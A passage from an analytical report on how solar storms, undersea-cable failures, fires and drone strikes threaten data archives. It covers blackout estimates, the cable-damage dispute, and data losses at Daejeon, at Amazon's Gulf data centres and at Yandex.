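Rivers and his co-authors tried to estimate the long blackout on a larger scale, but covered only Europe and North America. They counted an area as lost only if more than a third of its transformers overheated, because they assumed utilities had enough spares to replace up to a third. They estimated that even a 10,000-year storm would leave about 1% of the population without power for months or years.

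| Estimate | Storm | People without power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oughton's model in Eos | 100-year | 3.5 million in the US | Not modelled |
| Oughton's model in Eos | 250-year | Up to 5 million in the US | Not modelled |
| Lloyd's | Carrington-class, about 150-year | 20–40 million in the US | 16 days to 2 years |
| Rivers and colleagues | 10,000-year | 4.1 million in North America, 7.4 million in Europe | Months to years |

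The estimate in the last row is the weakest. Its storm statistics come from 37 years of measurements at a single station in Fresno, California. Journal reviewers objected that the map of ground conductivity was too smooth and that results for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The group could not afford the revisions and released the paper with a summary of the criticism. The result still illustrates how much the answer depends on spare transformers. With enough spares, a storm a hundred times rarer than Oughton's 100-year case would cause a long blackout for about the same number of North Americans.

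Even under Lloyd's higher estimate, nearly nine in ten Americans would still have power or would lose it only until the grid was restarted. The United States has three main grids, in the East, in the West and in Texas, and they are only weakly linked, so a collapse in one would not easily spread to the others. An archive with copies in Virginia and Oregon would therefore probably keep at least one copy online, or restore it within days. Two copies near Washington, D.C., would both be in the region that Lloyd's considered most at risk. Northern Virginia, just outside the capital, has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

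### Whether the storm itself could be stronger

Hapgood and colleagues describe the worst storm Britain should reasonably plan for, focusing on events that occur about once a century. In their scenario, the magnetic field changes by 5,000 nanotesla in a minute, a tenth of its normal strength, and the electric field at the ground exceeds 20 volts per kilometre. Each extreme spike lasts one to five minutes, and many smaller ones follow over the next hours or days. The group expects regional power cuts, possibly a cascade across the transmission network, and damage to "a number of transformers". It also warns that the south of Britain could suffer more than the north, because electric currents in the upper atmosphere move south and intensify in a severe storm.

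In July 2026 Nithin Sivadas of NASA and colleagues argued in *Nature* that a statistical illusion makes the Earth's response to the Sun seem to level off in extreme conditions. Physicists used to think the levelling off was real. When the solar wind was weak, doubling its electric field roughly doubled the disturbance near the Earth, but the strongest winds seemed to have less effect than this rule predicted.

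Most of the solar wind measurements come from a spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, and the wind can change on the way. An unusually high reading is often high partly by chance, and the wind that reaches the Earth is then weaker than the reading. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the Earth's response seems too weak for the measured wind when it is normal for the wind that arrived. Sivadas's team used spacecraft closer to the Earth to estimate the errors, and once they corrected for them, the response rose in a straight line with the strength of the wind. If so, an extreme solar wind could cause a storm nearly twice as intense as physicists had expected, according to *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (Physics Today, 2026). Sarah Vines of the Southwest Research Institute cautioned in the magazine that the older physical explanations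 may still be partly right.

The result does not double every estimate of blackout size. Oughton and colleagues used magnetic fields measured on the ground, which already include the Earth's actual response. The result is also based on an index of activity near the poles, which is only loosely related to the electric field under a power line in Virginia. The correction matters more for scenarios that start with the solar wind and calculate its effects. Co-author Doğacan Öztürk points out in the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* that industries use such worst cases to set their safety thresholds.

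There are other signs that utilities have planned for too mild a storm. *Mapping a magnetic superstorm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) compared the electric fields of the March 1989 storm with the hazard maps that utilities use, and found that the maps had much less detail and a much narrower range of values. In December 2025 the USGS released a map for a Carrington-scale storm, with the strongest fields in the East and Midwest. USGS geophysicist Jeffrey Love warned that such a storm could be "far more hazardous" than the industry is prepared for. However, the agency's worst case is disruption for days or weeks, much less than the upper end of the Lloyd's range.

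### What grid operators can do

Grid operators usually have most of a day's notice or more that a CME may be coming. But they learn the direction of its magnetic field, which largely determines how bad the storm will be, only when the CME passes the spacecraft between the Sun and the Earth. Lloyd's estimated that this gives them 15 to 30 minutes of warning. That is enough time to reduce the load on vulnerable lines, bring extra reactive power into service and cancel maintenance, but not to install new equipment.

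They can also switch off lines, because a disconnected line carries no GIC. New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, did this in May 2024 under a plan it had developed with the University of Otago. Lloyd's reports in *Counting the economic cost* that the country's electricity supply was unaffected. Switching off lines requires enough spare capacity on other lines to carry the load, and enough confidence in the forecast to risk a false alarm.

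Engineers can also protect transformers permanently by placing a capacitor, which lets alternating current through but blocks direct current, in a transformer's ground connection or in the line itself. Lloyd's estimated that each device would cost $100,000, or $100 million for the 1,000 most vulnerable US transformers. That is less than a tenth of the cost of one day of Oughton's 100-year blackout. But blocking the current at one transformer can push more of it through others, so engineers have to plan the devices for the whole network.

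Hydro-Québec strengthened its grid after 1989, partly by adding capacitors to its long lines, and installed a system that measures disturbances in real time. Some 24 years later, the utility said solar activity had not disrupted its transmission since the 1989 storm. This is encouraging, although no storm that strong tested the new equipment in those years.

### Replacing a transformer

A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build it to order for one site. Moving it may require a special railway wagon and reinforced bridges. Hapgood and colleagues expect a replacement to take one to two months if Britain has a suitable spare, and "much longer" if someone has to build one. They say Britain's electricity system operator now keeps more spares for this reason.

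New transformers have become much harder to get since Lloyd's published its figure of 5 to 16 months. By the mid-2020s, American buyers commonly waited two to four years. Utilities were replacing old equipment and connecting wind and solar farms while developers were building data centres, and a large data-centre campus needs its own substation with several big transformers. Utilities and developers compete for the output of the same few factories, many of them outside the United States. After a storm that damaged transformers in several countries, governments could put emergency orders first, but the factories could not quickly produce many more transformers.

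The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, has suggested that crews could install temporary transformers within days and run them until permanent ones arrive, according to Power Magazine. This could help a great deal if a storm destroyed ten transformers, but much less if hundreds failed together, because utilities would first need enough temporary units and crews.

### How long a data centre can run by itself

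When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre running for the few minutes its diesel generators need to take over. The data centre then depends on its fuel, and operators commonly store enough for one to three days. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings many of them use, requires at least 12 hours.

A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour. A data centre that draws 30 megawatts therefore needs about

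30,000 kW × 24 h × 0.25 L/kWh = 180,000 litres a day

or six full tanker lorries every day. A gigawatt campus would need about 200. Many operators have contracts for emergency deliveries, which work well when one site loses power. In a regional blackout, hospitals, water companies and telephone networks would want the same fuel. Lloyd's points out that fuel supplies themselves depend on pumps, and many of those need electricity. Generators also break down more often when they run for weeks, so spare parts and mechanics could run short even where fuel did not.

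A small archive that draws only 100 kilowatts burns 600 litres of fuel a day, so a 30,000-litre tank would last 50 days. Solar panels and batteries could keep part of the archive running for longer. Many large archives, though, share buildings with other customers and cannot decide alone how to use the remaining generator fuel.

An archive can also shut down before its fuel runs out. Staff can finish writing open files, store copies of the catalogue and decryption keys on site, and switch the machines off in order. This saves fuel for checking the copies later. Staff can plan the shutdown from the first day of a blackout, before they know whether the local transformers need to be reset or replaced.

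## The dispute over undersea internet cables

An archive with copies on several continents can survive a blackout that affects only one of them. But its staff need a network to compare and repair the copies, and nearly all data traffic between continents runs through undersea cables. In 2021 a computer scientist warned that a solar storm could disable many of these cables for months. A year later, engineers at Google, which owns some of the cables, replied that even a Carrington-class storm would not damage them.

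### How a cable gets its power

The data travel as light in glass fibres, which GICs cannot affect. The light fades with distance, so long cables contain repeaters, sealed amplifiers that boost it every 50 to 150 kilometres. A copper conductor inside the cable connects the repeaters in series, so the same current of about one ampere flows through all of them. Power supplies in the landing stations at the two ends drive this current, and the Earth completes the circuit.

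Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi of the University of California, Irvine, opened the dispute. Abdu Jyothi (2021), in *Solar Superstorms*, describes a typical 9,000-kilometre cable with about 130 repeaters and a supply of about 11,000 volts. At 0.8 ohms per kilometre and 1.1 amperes, the copper alone takes up

9,000 km × 0.8 Ω/km × 1.1 A ≈ 7,900 V

The repeaters use most of the remaining voltage, a little over 20 volts each. A geomagnetic storm induces another voltage in the circuit, which can either add to the supply voltage or oppose it.

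### The case for a months-long outage

Abdu Jyothi concluded that a strong solar storm could burn out repeaters, because engineers design them for about one ampere and geomagnetically induced currents can reach 100 to 130 amperes in such a storm. One failed repeater can make every fibre in the cable useless. A ship needs days or weeks to repair one damaged spot, and nobody has ever had to repair dozens of ocean cables at once.

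The location of undersea cables adds to the risk. About 31% of the places where they come ashore are more than 40 degrees from the equator, where solar storms are usually stronger, but only 16% of the world's people live that far from the equator.

Nobody had data on how repeaters respond to a severe storm, as Abdu Jyothi acknowledged, so she tried a wide range of failure rates. If each of a cable's n repeaters fails independently with probability p, the chance that the cable fails is

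P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each repeater has a 1% chance of failing, a cable with 130 repeaters has a 73% chance of losing at least one, which would disable the cable. She applied this rule to 441 undersea cables. At the same failure rate, with repeaters 150 kilometres apart, 14.9% of the undersea cables would fail, compared with 1.7% of long-distance land cables in the United States. Land cables did better because they are much shorter and many need no repeaters.

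Two further scenarios accounted for latitude. In the severe one, each repeater had a 100% chance of failing if its cable reached beyond 60 degrees, 10% if the cable's highest-latitude end lay between 40 and 60 degrees, and 1% otherwise. The mild scenario used a tenth of these rates. The severe scenario cut 43% of undersea cables and the mild one about 10%.

The results differ widely by region. In the severe scenario, the United States loses every cable to Europe, while Brazil keeps its link of only 6,200 kilometres to Portugal. Britain can still reach France and Norway. New Zealand can reach only Australia, and China keeps a single long-distance cable. Singapore stays connected to India, Indonesia and Australia. Even in the mild scenario, there is an 80% chance that all the cables between north-eastern North America and Europe fail.

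These results depend heavily on the assumed failure rates. A 6,600-kilometre Atlantic cable with a repeater every 150 kilometres has 44 repeaters, and if each has a 10% chance of failing, the cable has a 99% chance of failing. The model can identify which connections would fail first if repeaters were fragile, but it provides no evidence that they are.

### Google's measurements

A cable's power supply can be used to measure the voltage that a storm adds or removes. The supply keeps the current steady by adjusting its output to offset the change, and it logs each adjustment. Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, collected about a month of these logs from each of four cables, two across the Atlantic and two across the Pacific. They compared the logs with readings from magnetic observatories near the landing stations, using only fluctuations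 lasting about 2 to 17 minutes.

They also added one reading from the storm of March 1989, when the supply voltage of TAT-8, the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, rose about 300 volts above normal. The best fit to all the points was

V = 0.44 × J^0.97

where V is the extra voltage and J is the strength of the magnetic fluctuations. The fit explains 97% of the variation (R² = 0.97). Because the exponent is almost 1, a storm with fluctuations twice as strong produces nearly twice the voltage. The team repeated the fit without the 1989 reading, and the result was still consistent with it.

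Castellanos and his co-authors took the Carrington storm to be two or three times as strong as that of 1989, which gives just under 1,000 volts. Their example is an Atlantic cable 6,600 kilometres long, with a resistance of 1.3 ohms per kilometre. If "just under 1,000" means 950 volts, the storm would change the current by

950 V / (6,600 km × 1.3 Ω/km) ≈ 0.11 A

Even this change would not reach the repeaters as long as the power supply could compensate for it. Each of the cable's two supplies normally provides 5,226 volts but can provide up to 12,000, because either must be able to run the whole cable if the other breaks down. This leaves a margin of nearly 6,800 volts. Repeaters also contain diodes, typically rated at about 700 amperes, that divert surges around the amplifier. If a storm exceeded the voltage margin, the team expects the supply would shut down gently and stay off until staff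 could switch it on again.

### Why 100 amperes would not flow through a cable

Abdu Jyothi took the figure of 100 to 130 amperes from a study of Japan's 500-kilovolt power grid. GICs of that order occur in power grids. *Interplanetary Causes and Impacts of the 2024 May Superstorm on the Geosphere* (2024) reports about 40 amperes at Kondopoga in north-western Russia during the storm of May 2024. But the thin copper in an undersea cable has tens of times the resistance of the thick conductors in high-voltage lines, which is only a few hundredths of an ohm per kilometre.

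The formula for power lines, I = E × L / R, also applies to cables. A cable's resistance R is its resistance per kilometre, r, multiplied by its length L, so the length cancels out and the current depends only on r and the electric field E:

I = E / r

A storm would need an electric field of 80 volts per kilometre all the way across the ocean to drive 100 amperes through Abdu Jyothi's cable, which has a resistance of 0.8 ohms per kilometre. The worst case for Britain, on land, is a little over 20 volts per kilometre. *Transatlantic Earth Potential Variations During the March 1989 Magnetic Storms* (1989) reports a field of about 0.12 volts per kilometre on the TAT-8 cable. Abdu Jyothi's comparison therefore overstates the danger by a factor of hundreds.

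Her point about extra earth connections is harder to dismiss. Many long cables have them at branching units along the way, so a storm can act on each section separately. The electric field is stronger over a shallow continental shelf than in deep water, so a section there could carry more current than the cable's average. Even so, the local field would have to reach about 1 volt per kilometre to double the current through the repeaters.

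### How far Google's estimate can be stretched

Google's forecast extrapolates far beyond the company's own measurements. In the strongest storm the team describes from its 2021 logs, the voltage at each end of a cable between California and Chile rose by about 10 volts. The team forecasts a rise nearly a hundred times as large for a Carrington-class storm, and the 1989 reading is the only one from a storm of comparable size.

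That reading is itself uncertain. The 1989 measurements give a largest swing of 700 volts from peak to peak. If the voltage swung equally far above and below normal, the rise was about 350 volts, close to Google's figure. But Chakraborty, Hartinger and colleagues, in *Validating SCUBAS Predictions of Geomagnetically Induced Voltage in Submarine Cables*, describe surges of up to 700 volts. The size of the worst storm is also in dispute, since Abdu Jyothi puts the 1989 storm at only a tenth of the strength of the one in May 1921. Simple scaling gives the following extra voltages:

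| Strength compared with 1989 | If 1989 added 300 V | If 1989 added 700 V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 900 V | 2,100 V |
| 10 times | 3,000 V | 7,000 V |

The two power supplies in Google's example could together add about 13,500 volts, enough for all four cases. If one had already failed, the other would be running the whole cable at about 10,450 volts and could add only about 1,550 more, enough for just the mildest case. A cable is therefore most exposed when one landing station has lost power, for instance because a blackout has outlasted its generator fuel. The likely result would still be a shutdown, because the supply runs out of spare voltage only when the storm's voltage opposes it, and the current then falls.

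The two sides also disagree about seawater. Abdu Jyothi argued that the ocean makes matters worse because it conducts so well. Castellanos and his co-authors replied that this is why it shields the cable: currents in the water weaken the magnetic fluctuations before they reach the seabed. The depth at which a fluctuation falls to 37% of its surface strength is

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here ρ is the resistivity of seawater, about 0.3 ohm-metres, f is the frequency and μ is the magnetic permeability. For a fluctuation that takes 10 seconds, δ is about 900 metres, and 4 kilometres of water blocks 99% of it. For one that takes 1,000 seconds, δ is nearly 9 kilometres, and over 60% gets through. This formula ignores the rock below, but it suggests that deep water gives little protection against slow changes.

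Google's team concluded that almost all the voltage arises at the coasts, partly because longer cables in its sample did not show larger voltage changes. Chakraborty and his co-authors found that the seabed and the coasts both contribute significantly. Mecozzi (2022), a physicist at the University of L'Aquila, predicted that the voltage follows the size of the magnetic disturbance, whereas Google's measure includes only the disturbance's faster fluctuations. Engineers therefore still disagree about which property of a storm to scale up when estimating the effects of a larger one.

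### Measurements from later storms

Chakraborty's group built SCUBAS, a model that divides a cable's route into sections by water depth and calculates the voltage in each. In the 2026 validation paper, the group tested it on two storms. In February 1958, callers on TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable, heard loud squawks and faint whispers as the storm alternately added to and opposed the power supply's voltage. In 1989, TAT-8 kept working, but the storm pushed its voltage regulation to the limit. The model reproduced the peak voltages with a median error below 30%.

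The storm of May 2024 allowed researchers to test the model on a modern cable. The operator of the Australia–Japan Cable, which runs 12,800 kilometres from Sydney to Kitakyushu by way of Guam, shared its voltage records. Chakraborty, Boteler and colleagues compared the model with the records for the stretch between Guam and Japan in *An investigation of geomagnetic effects on modern submarine cables*. The model reproduced the timing and the slow changes but underestimated the peaks in the storm's most intense phase, which matter most for estimating a worst case. The team left Carrington-class storms to future work and called the vulnerability of modern cables "insufficiently quantified".

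Cable companies are more confident. In *Space weather and the impact on submarine cable systems*, the Australian operator Vocus reports a year of voltage logs from three of its cable systems. The voltage changes generally stayed within tolerance, but the logs covered only low to moderate storms.

Much of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Google and Vocus sell services that depend on cables, and a Google research award supports the Chakraborty group's *Submarine Cable Monitoring (Google GARA)* project, which is developing storm alerts for operators. For commercial and security reasons, operators rarely release their logs, so outsiders can't easily check the results. But cable owners also have a reason to be accurate, since they would pay for the repairs if they were wrong, and the 1989 readings were taken before Google existed.

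On balance, the measurements support Google's main conclusion. A Carrington-class storm would probably interrupt few cables and destroy even fewer. The paper's claim that cables could withstand a storm ten times as strong is much less well supported.

### What happens when the grid fails

Castellanos and his co-authors wrote that a large storm threatens the internet mainly through its effect on power grids. Abdu Jyothi's next paper, *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023), moved toward this view. It treats the direct threat to communications as the lesser one and examines how much of the internet depends on the same grids.

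The study maps 43 synchronous grids, large networks whose generators all run in step. A failure can spread through such a grid, so Abdu Jyothi counts each one as a single failure zone. Nearly 65% of the internet's main public components, such as routers and the exchange points where networks meet, are in fewer than ten of these grids. Amazon's cloud service had 87 availability zones, groups of data centres designed to fail independently of one another. Many of them share a grid, and all 87 depend on just 19 grids. An archive that keeps copies in three availability zones of one region still has all three on one grid.

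Data centres and exchange points generally have backup power for 24 to 48 hours, but this may not keep them online, because the repeaters of long-distance land cables stand in roadside huts and take electricity from the local grid. A data centre with its own solar panels could keep running but lose its connection if the grid failed. This complicates the 2021 finding that land cables are safer, because a land route may need backup power at every hut, whereas generators at the ends of an undersea cable can power all of it.

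If the grid of eastern North America failed completely, nearly all internet paths across the Atlantic would disappear. If either that grid or continental Europe's failed, nearly 20% of the world's internet routers would lose power. A blackout in Brazil on 15 August 2023 reached every state but one and caused widespread internet outages.

The study's solar-storm scenarios are much more pessimistic than the physics supports. In the more severe one, every grid with any territory more than 40 degrees from the equator fails completely, for a total of 20 grids. In the milder one, the limit is 50 degrees and ten grids fail. California lies mostly below 40 degrees but loses power in the more severe scenario because it shares a grid with places farther north. Real failures often stop well short of a grid's borders, as in August 2003, when most of the eastern North American grid kept running. The count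 of 19 separate grids is more useful to an archivist than the storm scenarios because it applies to blackouts of any cause.

### Archives on a divided internet

A network partition is a split in which computers on each side can reach one another but not those on the other side. It can temporarily cut off access to an archive, but it doesn't destroy files. Abdu Jyothi advises important services to prepare for a partition by distributing their data and functions so that they could work independently in North America, Eurasia and Australia. Satellites could carry some urgent messages, but they have far less capacity than the cables, and the same storm might damage them.

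If the internet splits between continents, readers in Europe can use an archive only if they have local copies of its files, catalogue, software and decryption keys, and a local system for checking passwords. Staff can test this in advance by blocking all traffic to other continents for a day and trying to open a sample of files.

Adding new material is harder because many storage systems accept a change only after a majority of the copies confirm it, which prevents conflicting versions. If an archive has two copies in North America and one in Europe, and the connection between the continents fails, the North American copies are still a majority and can accept new files, but the European copy can only be read. If the three copies were on three isolated continents, none could accept new files, and web pages or records that existed only briefly during the split could be lost permanently.

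The alternative is to let each side add files and merge the collections later. This suits archives better than banks, because archivists seldom change old files. Checksums can identify the files that both sides already hold. Conflicts arise mainly in the catalogue, where two librarians may have edited the same entry. The safest rule is to keep both versions until a person has compared them.

Repairs also become harder, because the staff cannot replace a damaged file with a good copy from overseas. With two copies on each continent, they could keep making repairs throughout the split. They should also stop the software from treating every unreachable copy as destroyed. Otherwise it might start replacing them all immediately, filling the remaining disks and using up generator fuel.

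If the split lasted for months, people could carry the data. A thousand hard disks of 20 terabytes each weigh less than a tonne and hold 20 petabytes. An aircraft that took ten hours to deliver them would move data at an average of

20 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 / 36,000 s ≈ 4.4 terabits per second

A ship that took ten days would still average about 185 gigabits per second, not counting the time needed to fill the disks and read them.

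## Data centres destroyed in South Korea, the Gulf and Russia

Unlike power cuts and broken cables, fires and drones can destroy an archive's disks. Between September 2025 and October 2026, they destroyed or badly damaged data centres in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Russia. The owners eventually recovered much of their data. Most of the data they lost permanently had existed only at the damaged sites.

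### The Daejeon fire

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs the government's main computer systems. On 26 September 2025, workers in a server room at its Daejeon centre were replacing lithium batteries from the backup power supply when one exploded.

An overheated lithium cell releases flammable gas and enough heat to set off its neighbours, so battery fires are hard to put out. This one burned for nearly 22 hours. It caused no serious casualties, but 647 government systems stopped working. The fire destroyed 96 of them, all in the same computer room, but did not directly damage the other 551.

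Restarting the surviving systems was slow. By the morning of 2 October only 110 of the 647 systems were working, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. On the floor where the fire broke out, crews had to take equipment apart, remove the dust and test each piece. The government called in every specialist cleaning firm it could find nationwide, hoping to finish in one week instead of two, and brought in experts from two research institutes.

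The national system for reporting infectious diseases stayed down until 28 October. A long outage can leave a permanent gap in the records even if every old file survives, because new events may go unrecorded. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency avoided this by taking reports of the most dangerous diseases by telephone and, within a day, setting up an online form for less urgent ones. Once the system was back, local health centres uploaded the official reports from the outage. When the agency compared the two sets of records, the temporary forms contained 3,913 cases and the restored system 4,098, a difference of less than 5%.

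### The loss of the G-Drive

One of the 96 destroyed systems was the G-Drive, online storage where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. Within a week, the interior ministry declared it a complete loss.

Many other systems in the building were better protected than the G-Drive, which had neither a remote backup nor a standby server. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that 352 of the 647 systems had a remote backup to protect against permanent loss, mostly at a centre in Gongju. Only 28 had a standby server that could take over immediately and shorten an outage, and none of the 96 destroyed systems had one.

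Officials explained that the G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance" storage, which made an external backup impossible. Its size is a weak excuse, since 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each would have held everything. The slow speed is a better one. If the G-Drive could have delivered one gigabyte per second, a full copy would have taken

858 × 10¹² bytes / 10⁹ bytes per second = 858,000 s ≈ 10 days

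At a tenth of that speed it would have taken over three months. But only the first copy takes so long, because later backups have to copy only new and changed files.

Reports put the number of people who lost files at either 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies or 125,000 "actual" users. The larger figure probably counts everyone whose agency used the G-Drive, and the smaller one only those who kept files there, so the smaller is the better estimate. On that estimate, each person lost an average of nearly 7 gigabytes, enough for thousands of documents.

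The most important papers probably survived because officials also store documents for approval and reporting in a separate system called Onnara. Lim Jeonggyu, a director at the interior ministry, said the government believed all final reports were safe there. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had kept all its work on the G-Drive instead of on PCs. Its staff tried to rebuild their files from emails, printouts, official letters and anything recently saved on their own computers. It is unclear how much they recovered, but older drafts and notes were the least likely to turn up in any of these places. Future historians may therefore find much less about how the government reached its decisions in these years than about what it decided.

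### What South Korea changed

A year after the fire, the government had rewritten its rules for about 15,000 public computer systems. Under the old grading, some systems that protect lives and property had a low priority. The new grades run from A1 to A4 and depend on how much a failure would harm the public (Han, 2026, *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*). After a disaster, an A1 system should be working again within an hour, A2 within 3 to 12 hours, A3 within one to five days and A4 within three weeks. For A1, agencies must run a second system with the same functions in a separate data centre. The rules also require backups, off-site copies and recovery drills.

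These targets limit how long an outage lasts. The amount of data lost depends on how old the latest copy is. A fire can destroy up to a day's work if backups are nightly, or up to a month's if they are monthly. Copying in real time reduces the loss to seconds, but it also copies mistakes, so a file deleted by accident disappears from both sites. An archive therefore needs some older copies as well.

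Much of this was still a plan in October 2026. The government was about to start building standby systems for 13 of Daejeon's most important services, including the population register and the ambulance service, and expected to finish by mid-2027. It also wanted Gongju to hold real-time copies of another 121 Daejeon systems by then, but the servers needed to run those systems there might not be ready until 2028.

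Inspectors also checked all 1,459 public facilities that house such systems and found 56 where lithium batteries were not properly separated from other equipment. NIRS finished separating the batteries at Daejeon in January 2026, and the government plans to close the whole site by 2030. It has not decided where all the systems will go, but some will move to private clouds. In December 2026 the science ministry's disaster committee approved compulsory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major equipment in data centres, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026).

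### How availability zones work

Commercial cloud providers design their systems on the assumption that a data centre can burn down. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into 39 regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, each containing one or more data centres. A "meaningful distance" separates the zones in a region, but Fortune (2026) reports that they are all within 100 kilometres of each other.

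The distance is a compromise. Zones should be too far apart for one fire or flood to reach two of them, but signals have to pass between them quickly. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between zones 100 kilometres apart takes

2 × 100 km / 200,000 km/s = 0.001 s

A database can wait a thousandth of a second for another zone to confirm each change, but if the other copy were 5,000 kilometres away, every change would take 50 times as long. Copies in other regions are therefore usually slightly out of date, and customers have to set them up and pay for them.

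Customers also choose how to store data within a region. The disk of a rented virtual machine normally exists in only one zone, whereas Amazon's main file store, S3, normally spreads every file over at least three. Three full copies would take up a lot of space, so large cloud stores often use erasure coding, which needs less. For example, a provider could cut a file into six pieces, calculate three extra pieces from them and put three pieces in each of three zones. Any six of the nine pieces are enough to rebuild the file.

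The nine pieces take up 1.5 times as much space as the original, half of what three full copies would need, and the file survives the loss of any one zone. If two zones burn down, only three pieces remain and the file is permanently lost, even if those pieces are undamaged.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes, a drone strike hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire" in the zone mec1-az2, 404 Media reported. A second Emirati zone, mec1-az3, also failed, and Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the country. The Stack said this was apparently the first physical attack on a data centre of one of the largest cloud companies. In Bahrain, a drone struck near another Amazon site and damaged it.

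Amazon reported structural damage, failed power supplies and water damage from the fire-fighting. With two of the three Emirati zones down, S3 began to return many errors. *Amazon Web Services under fire* explains that AWS builds its regions to withstand the loss of one zone, but not two at once. At this stage Amazon estimated that recovery would take at least a day.

More than six months later, on 15 September, Amazon announced that it was "unable to restore access" to anything that customers had kept only in mec1-az2 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon also gave up on data that existed only in the Bahrain region. Damage there affected several zones and was more than even Amazon's multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

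Storing data in several zones therefore protected customers differently in the two countries. In the Emirates, Amazon wrote off only the data held solely in mec1-az2, and it was still trying to recover data from the other damaged zone and from services that use the whole region. In Bahrain, even customers who had paid for storage in several zones could lose everything they kept there. Using several zones works well against accidents, which rarely strike two zones on the same day, but in a war an enemy within range of one zone is usually within range of them all.

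Most customers were able to resume work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. In March, Amazon had told customers to recover from backups in other regions and suggested the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, according to CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*.

Some customers could not legally move their data abroad. Government agencies, banks and hospitals are often subject to data residency rules, which require them to keep data inside the country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how these customers had to endure the outage. They could have kept a second copy with another provider at home, but the same drones could have reached it. Ukraine's parliament had dealt with this problem in February 2022, days before the full-scale Russian invasion, by changing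 the law so that public bodies could store data in foreign clouds.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026, Ukraine hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company. Drones struck the centres in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga by 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

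After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites, as such systems are meant to do. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that connectivity on the company's network still fell to about 70% of normal. Drones then hit two of the remaining sites. The attacks stopped all work at Sasovo and Vladimir and completely disabled several modules at Kaluga.

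The resulting outage disrupted Yandex's email, taxi and payment services, as well as news sites, a restaurant chain's app, Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg and services that diabetics use to monitor their blood sugar. The state railways, the digital bank T-Bank and the mobile operator MegaFon also had problems, according to *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (Yoon, 2026). People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. One user complained of having no money for food because it was all in a Yandex account. Yandex replied that the money was safe but could not say when its services would be back to normal.

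The loss of data was much smaller. On 10 November, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in Yandex Cloud, its hosting service. It could not restore the remaining 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the G-Drive.

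This estimate is rough because it comes from applying Yandex's percentage to the company's report on its 2025 results. Meduza also puts the number of lost files in the tens of millions. If both figures are right, the average file was at least a gigabyte, which is plausible for copies of whole virtual disks but not for ordinary documents.

The 2.84% is Yandex's own figure, and it measures only the volume of data lost, not how many customers were affected or how important their data were. It also covers only Yandex Cloud, not consumer services such as Mail and Disk. But it probably overstates the permanent loss, because some customers must have kept copies elsewhere.

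Yandex then began backing up every new virtual machine unless the customer opts out. Customers previously had to switch on backups themselves, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). The change may prevent more losses than any new building, since people often assume that anything in "the cloud" has a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has also opened new zones at secret locations.

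### How far fire and war resemble a solar storm

In a solar storm, the G-Drive's disks would have stopped when the power and fuel ran out, but nearly all of the 858 terabytes would have been readable once the electricity returned. The permanent losses in Daejeon, the Gulf and Russia are therefore weak evidence of how much data a storm would destroy.

The 551 Daejeon systems that the fire did not directly damage are a closer comparison. Even if all 110 systems working on 2 October belonged to this group, four-fifths of it was still down nearly a week after the fire. NIRS had to deal with dust, which a storm would not cause. But it helped that the rest of the country still had power and that the government could concentrate its experts and cleaning firms on one building. After a regional blackout, hundreds of data centres might need such help in the same week.

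A storm is more likely than a fire to affect every zone in a region. In the Gulf, drones had to damage each site separately. If a storm brought down the grid that the zones share, they would all switch to generators at once and might run out of fuel within a day or two of each other. In the erasure-coding example, a file would be unreadable until at least two zones were working again, but no piece of it would be lost.

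Amazon could also direct customers in the Gulf to three other parts of the world because its data centres there were running normally. But a severe solar storm could disturb grids in North America and northern Europe on the same night. The regions that still had power might then lack capacity for the millions of customers trying to move there at once.

A storm, unlike the Daejeon fire, comes with some warning. In the 17.6 hours that the CME of 1859 took to arrive, a network link of 100 gigabits per second running at full speed could carry

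100 × 10⁹ / 8 bytes/s × 17.6 × 3,600 s ≈ 790 terabytes

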